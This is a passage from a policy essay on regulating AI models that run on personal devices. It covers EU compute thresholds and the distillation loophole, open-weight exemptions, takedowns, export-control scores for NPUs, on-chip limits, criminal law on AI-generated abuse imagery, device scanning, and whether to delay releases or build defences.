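A phone-sized model with 3 billion weights would need about 556 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 operations. No such model comes close, since Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion. A 32-billion-weight model, which fits on a gaming card, would need 52 trillion. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the weights used per token count, so gpt-oss-120B, which uses 5.1 billion per token, would need more than 300 trillion. Nearly every model that people can run at home therefore falls below the threshold for the heavier duties.

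That is partly intentional. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute is the most suitable measure for choosing which general-purpose models to examine more closely, because it correlates with capability and risk. Such a threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models, which few people can run at home.

### How a distilled model stays under the threshold

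In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher" model. Suppose the teacher took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, five times the EU threshold. It uses 100 billion weights per token and generates one trillion tokens of training text, at two operations per weight for each token. The student has 3 billion weights, and the developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens in total.

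| Step | Operations | Counts towards the student's total? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 5 × 10^25 | No |
| Writing the training text | 2 × 10^23 | Yes, unless the developer publishes the text |
| Training the student | 2.7 × 10^23 | Yes |

The student's official total is 4.7 × 10^23, about a twentieth of the threshold, although it learned from a model well above the threshold. The rules in the last column come from guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued in July. Under them, the developer must also count text that it generated and discarded, so if it generated 100 samples and kept the best 10, all 100 count.

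The Commission seems to have softened its position, because *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) describes the Commission's draft guidelines as supporting the inclusion of teacher models. New York also softened its RAISE Act, which originally covered any model distilled from a frontier model. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended version dropped this clause. The law now applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, the same threshold as California's (Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models*).

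There is a reasonable case for not counting the teacher's compute, because a student is usually weaker than its teacher and counting it would apply the heaviest duties to thousands of small models that summarise emails. But leaving it out also gives developers a way to evade the rules. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, list distillation as one of four loopholes, along with fine-tuning, enlarging an existing model and spending more compute on inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites their example of a developer that trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only the student.

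Lowering the threshold would not solve this. Ansari also cites Puri, who found that models well below current thresholds can pose serious safety risks, but that a limit low enough to catch them would disrupt much harmless research and business.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Comparing capabilities works for an exceptionally capable small model but much less well for a local model, because by the time a model with a dangerous ability can run on a gaming graphics card, the most advanced models are usually more capable still. The local model could then be dangerous without coming close to them in capability, and the Commission would have to rely on its impact instead.

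### Open-source exemptions and private users

Developers of open-weight models have fewer duties under the Act if anyone may use, change and share the model for free and its weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. They don't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and a foreign developer doesn't need a representative in the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. They may sell optional support, but they lose the exemption if they charge for the model or if it is found to pose systemic risk.

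Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3 70B, that would be about 2 × 10^24 operations. Sokhansanj cites a cost of $200 for removing a model's safeguards, which at an assumed two dollars per GPU-hour buys roughly 10^20 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold. Someone who removes the safeguards and publishes the result will therefore almost never become a "provider" under this rule.

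The Act's duties for "deployers", the people and organisations that use AI systems, also do not apply to a person using one for purely personal, non-professional purposes. This covers an accountant who uses a local model to plan a holiday, but not her use of it to work on her employer's spreadsheets. The exception protects privacy, and authorities would have great difficulty enforcing a stricter rule.

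Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models, order them to recall models from the market, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall can end official distribution, but it doesn't remove existing copies, many of which are of older models. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the rules, and the Commission doesn't expect them to retrain these models or undo their training on specific data where that is impossible or disproportionately difficult.

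### Model websites and app stores

Most people find open-weight models through a few large websites, so a government can put pressure on those sites even when it can't identify the users. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to let people report illegal content and to deal with the reports. A government could go further and require the sites to scan uploads or keep records of who uploaded what.

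Taking down copies of a popular model rarely makes it unavailable. Meta gave the first Llama only to approved researchers in February 2023, but within about a week somebody had posted the weights as a torrent, which lets users download a file from one another without a central site. Meta had some copies taken down, but others kept circulating. In August 2024, the company Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model trained on images in which researchers had found child abuse material, from Hugging Face. Other users soon uploaded copies to the same website.

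Takedowns can still reduce harm, though they don't stop offenders who already have the files. A teenager looking for a way to make fake nudes of a classmate may give up if the first few links are dead. Removing a model trained on one victim matters more than removing a famous model that is already on thousands of disks, because sites can remove it before many people have copied it. Speed therefore matters more for small, specialised files than for general-purpose models.

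App stores have more control, especially on iPhones, where most people can install apps only through Apple's store. A store can reject an app that advertises fake nudes, but an app that opens any model the user chooses is harder to judge because the reviewer can't know which model that will be. Competition law also weakens Apple's control in the EU, where the Digital Markets Act requires the company to allow rival app stores.

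### What score does an NPU get under US export controls?

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. It ranks chips by "total processing performance":

score = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second × bits per number.

TOPS ratings usually count each multiplication and each addition separately, so a 40-TOPS NPU performs 20 trillion multiply-and-adds a second. With 8-bit numbers, its score under US export controls is 2 × 20 × 8 = 320. The main threshold, dating from October 2023, is 4,800, or 15 times as high. Some data-centre chips are controlled from a score of 1,600, depending on their performance per square millimetre.

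| Chip | Advertised TOPS | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for a Copilot+ PC | 40 | 320 at 8 bits |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon X2 Plus | Up to 80 | 640 at 8 bits |
| Intel's current robotics platform, all processors together | 180 | 1,440 if the figure is for 8 bits |
| Intel's chip promised for 2028 | 700 | 5,600 if for 8 bits, 2,800 if for 4 bits |

Laptop NPUs are thus far below the controls' threshold today, though the last row of the table shows that this may change. It also shows why leaving the precision unstated can matter in law as well as in advertising. The controls already affect gaming cards. Nvidia's RTX 4090 scores about 5,300, and the company made a slightly slower version for China.

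The score doesn't measure memory, which largely determines what a local model can do. A computer with 128 gigabytes of fast shared memory could run far larger models than a 40-TOPS laptop and still score below 4,800. Export controls also don't affect what people do with chips sold domestically. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls them useless for stopping someone from stacking eight GPUs in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips.

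### Limits built into the chip

Some researchers propose chips that enforce rules themselves. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI, mostly with data centres in mind. Four of the proposals could in principle apply to a phone or laptop:

- **Metering.** A counter inside the chip records how many operations it has performed, and may stop the chip at a limit.
- **Off-switches.** Petrie's design scatters thousands of small security blocks over the chip. Each block has an allowance that runs down with use, and stops a vital part of the chip unless a fresh, signed licence arrives.
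- **Licences with a fallback.** When the licence expires, the chip drops to 1% of its normal speed instead of stopping.
- **Location checks.** Trusted servers send the chip a challenge and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away.

Space on the chip is a small obstacle. Petrie's blocks take fewer than 40,000 transistors each, so 10,000 of them would use under 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip. On a phone chip with 20 billion transistors, the share would be less than 2%. Ansari suspects that 40,000 transistors is too few for a block that is also protected against voltage tampering and power measurements, so the share could be higher.

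Time is a bigger problem. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that enough chips would take another four years to spread, for a total of five and a half to eight years. That estimate is for AI data-centre chips, which a few companies buy in bulk. By contrast, about a billion phones able to run generative AI have probably already shipped without on-chip limits. If owners retired 15% of the remaining unrestricted devices each year, 44% would still be in use five years after the last one shipped. People who wanted to avoid the limits could keep an old device for much longer.

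Metering has a further problem on consumer devices, because harmful use needs so little computation. A laptop that wrote 50 tokens a second for eight hours, using 3 billion weights per token, would perform about 9 × 10^15 operations. A 40-TOPS NPU running at its peak could perform 1.2 × 10^18 in the same time. A limit low enough to prevent this use would have to stop the NPU at less than 1% of its capacity, and ordinary photo editing or video calls might reach that limit first. A count of operations also doesn't show whether the text produced is harmful. Metering makes more sense for training frontier models, because nobody would do that much computation unintentionally.

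An off-switch could stop a chip altogether, but every device would have to contact a licensing authority from time to time. That would end the offline use that makes local models attractive to criminals and to aid workers in remote areas. The authority might learn when and where each device was in use. A mistake or a security breach could disable millions of phones. Ansari expects many countries to reject a system that lets a few chip-producing states, led by the United States, switch off their hardware.

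Owners also have physical access to the chip. Ansari argues that protection doesn't have to be perfect if breaking it costs more than obeying the rules, and notes that attacks with laboratory equipment don't scale to thousands of chips. But an offender needs only one working machine, and somebody may find a software flaw that unlocks every device of the same type. If the limit applied only to the NPU, the offender could use the CPU, which generated answers faster than the NPU in most tests on phones. Putting limits in every CPU and GPU would mean regulating all general-purpose computers. Ansari quotes a sceptic, Mueller, who considers AI computation "just distributed computing" and thinks controlling it is unrealistic.

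Ansari's evidence therefore most strongly supports hardware limits when a treaty requires counting chips in large data centres. Toner is likewise pessimistic about using such hardware features against terrorists but thinks they could help the US and China verify compliance with an agreement on advanced AI.

### Punishing what people do

Criminal law applies on any device, with or without an internet connection. In the UK, it is an offence to make or possess a photorealistic indecent image of a child, even if a computer generated it. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, also creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI model designed to produce child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison.

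The offence for tools lets the police act before they find any pictures. An add-on file trained on one victim has no innocent use, so finding it on a disk is strong evidence. Finding a general image model is not, because millions of people have one for ordinary purposes, and the offence covers only models made or adapted for abuse. Testing whether a model can produce abuse images would risk breaking the law, but a later amendment lets approved organisations do it. Developers could therefore find the problem before release.

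The EU has added bans to the AI Act on AI systems that generate child abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The bans are due to apply from 2 December 2026. They will probably affect companies that offer nudify tools much more than people who run a model privately, because the Act has an exception for personal use. National criminal law has to deal with private offenders.

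Enforcement against purely offline use seems rare, judging by public cases. In *United States v. Anderegg*, prosecutors accuse a Wisconsin man of using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of abuse images. Investigators found him because Instagram reported messages he had allegedly sent to a 15-year-old boy, not because anyone detected his use of the model. Hugh Nelson and the suspects in Operation Cumberland had also been in contact with other people.

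The law also limits what governments can reach. In the Wisconsin case, a federal judge dismissed the possession charge in February 2025 because a 1969 Supreme Court decision protects the private possession of obscene material at home. The government appealed, and the charges of producing the images and sending them to a minor remained. British law has no such exception for abuse images, so keeping the same file on a laptop at home could lead to a conviction in Britain but not in the United States.

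A new offence may deter people who fear a search, and it lets a court punish an offender whose computer the police have seized for another reason. The British bill also allows border officers to make a traveller unlock a device if they suspect the traveller poses a sexual risk to children. But an offence doesn't help the police decide which of millions of private computers to examine.

### Should every device scan for illegal images?

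Compulsory scanning would address that problem by making each phone or computer check its owner's files. Apple planned a similar system in 2021. It would have compared photos being uploaded to iCloud with a list of known abuse images, and Apple would have reviewed an account after about 30 matches. Security researchers and privacy groups objected, and Apple dropped the plan in 2022.

Lawmakers have since argued about whether to require something similar in messaging apps. The European Commission proposed compulsory detection orders in 2022, but EU member states left them out of their joint negotiating position in November 2025. Britain's Online Safety Act lets the regulator, Ofcom, require services to use approved detection technology, though the government has said Ofcom won't use this power on encrypted messages until the technology can work without weakening privacy.

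Supporters of scanning on the device point out that end-to-end encryption prevents a messaging company from seeing what its users send, so the device may be the only place where anyone can detect an abuse image. If the system works as planned, matching against a list of known images reveals nothing about a user's other pictures. It could also help people like Olivia, whose abuse ended years ago but whose pictures still circulate.

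Opponents reply that a phone that can search for one kind of file can search for others if the list is changed. The owner couldn't check the list, since publishing it would help offenders avoid detection and might identify victims. A government that wanted to find political leaflets could order the company that maintained the list to add them, without needing new technology. Matching can also fail. Within weeks of Apple's announcement, researchers had made harmless-looking images that its software wrongly matched to other images.

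AI-generated images weaken the case for matching, because a new picture is not on any list. The device would need a classifier to judge what each picture shows, which makes more mistakes than matching does. If people in one country took 100 million photos a day and one in a million showed abuse, a classifier that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 innocent photos would report about 10,000 innocent photos and at most 100 real ones. Many of the innocent photos would be family pictures or photos parents took for a doctor.

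Compulsory scanning would monitor everyone with an ordinary phone but miss many of the offenders who worry police most. People who train models on abuse images mostly work on PCs, where they can install another operating system and remove the scanner. A narrower measure would blur nude pictures on a child's phone without reporting anything. It avoids the danger of a secret search list and could protect children from pressure to send pictures, but it would do nothing about images that adults make offline.

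### The case for delay

Since governments can do so little about weights on private devices, some researchers want to keep the most dangerous ones from getting there. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this can work for a while but not for ever. They write a model's performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where i is the money spent on training compute, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both functions improve over time, with two results. Under the access effect, an existing ability becomes cheaper, so more people can train a model that has it. Under the performance effect, the same budget buys a better model, so the biggest spenders stay ahead and usually discover new abilities first.

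The access effect can be fast. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost of training a model to a given ability by a factor of about 3.6 each year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $2 million in three years. Language models may follow a different curve, but the cost of reaching a given ability is falling for them too.

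Publishing the weights skips this process, because everyone else gets the ability without paying for training. Pilz and colleagues call the result "irreversible proliferation". The strongest reason to delay a release is that the developer can't undo it. Delay also requires overseeing only a few large developers, which is much less intrusive than inspecting millions of laptops.

This approach works only if every capable developer takes part. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by months, and several of the leading ones come from China. If the US made its companies wait two years, people could download a comparable Chinese model long before then. Distillation also undermines the approach, since a rival can train a model on a closed model's answers without stealing its weights.

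A permanent ban would demand far more control. Toner asks readers to imagine that each year it took less uranium and less enrichment to make a nuclear weapon. Inspectors could begin with a few enrichment plants but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. Model weights, by contrast, are a file that anyone can copy.

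### The case for adaptation

Toner proposes to treat the gap between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its spread as an "adaptation buffer", a period for building defences. Frontier models show what criminals will soon be able to do, which gives everyone else some warning:

length of buffer = date the ability becomes widely available − date experts can clearly foresee it.

A government can give defenders more time to prepare by delaying the release of weights or by paying for tests that reveal an ability earlier. Suppose evaluators see an ability coming six months before a frontier model has it, and it reaches gaming cards a year after the frontier model, so defenders have 18 months. Spotting the ability six months sooner would add as much time as delaying open release by six months, and it wouldn't need the agreement of every foreign developer.

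The defences need not involve AI. In what she offers as a layperson's sketch, Toner includes helping hospitals and power companies improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, storing protective equipment and preparing for recovery after a large attack. Pilz and colleagues add that owners of the best models could use them to find software flaws before weaker models do. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise presents adaptation as a way to complement limits on capabilities, not replace them.

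Controls on materials and equipment still work when nobody can monitor how a model is used. Anyone building a weapon of mass destruction has to obtain both, and a company that checks orders for synthetic DNA can refuse a dangerous sequence whether the customer got the idea from a model on a laptop, a cloud service or a textbook. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* therefore goes too far when it warns that local models have put an end to detecting misuse that could help someone build such weapons.

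Adaptation can fail if the buffer is too short. A hospital may take years to replace old equipment, and Toner admits she doesn't like society's chances if several new threats arrive at once. She also worries that new techniques could suddenly make models people already have much better at hacking. The adaptive worm described earlier suggests this is realistic, since its creators got much of the improvement from software around a model that was already public. Such a sudden improvement might leave almost no buffer. Pilz and colleagues point out that in some fields, perhaps biotechnology, attackers may keep the advantage even against defenders with better models.

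### What would settle the choice?

The two strategies overlap, because Toner supports limited delay and objects mainly to trying to stop the spread permanently. In practice, a government has to decide how much to spend, and how much freedom to restrict, to gain another year of delay.

The easiest evidence to collect is how long open-weight models take to match an ability that developers have withheld. If they took two or three years, delay would look effective. If they took only months despite the restrictions, the money spent on enforcement would probably do more good in hospitals and laboratories.

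A delay also does little good if nobody uses it to fix security flaws. Governments could measure what share of hospitals and water companies fix a serious flaw within 30 days, and whether that share rises after a warning. If it doesn't, a longer delay would only postpone the damage.

For hacking, researchers could repeat the worm experiment on a network with normal patching and active defences. The original worm compromised about 70% of machines that had neither. If it compromised 5% of a well-defended network, that would strongly support adaptation. If it still compromised half, the case for holding back the next generation of weights would be much stronger. For biology, the most useful test would measure what novices achieve in a laboratory when some have a local model and others have only a search engine.

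Neither strategy offers much protection against abuse imagery, because offenders have had the models for years and a software update can't protect a child whose photograph is already online. Police forces could supply the missing evidence about enforcement by reporting how many seized computers contain an image model adapted for abuse, and how many of the owners of those computers had never shared a picture.
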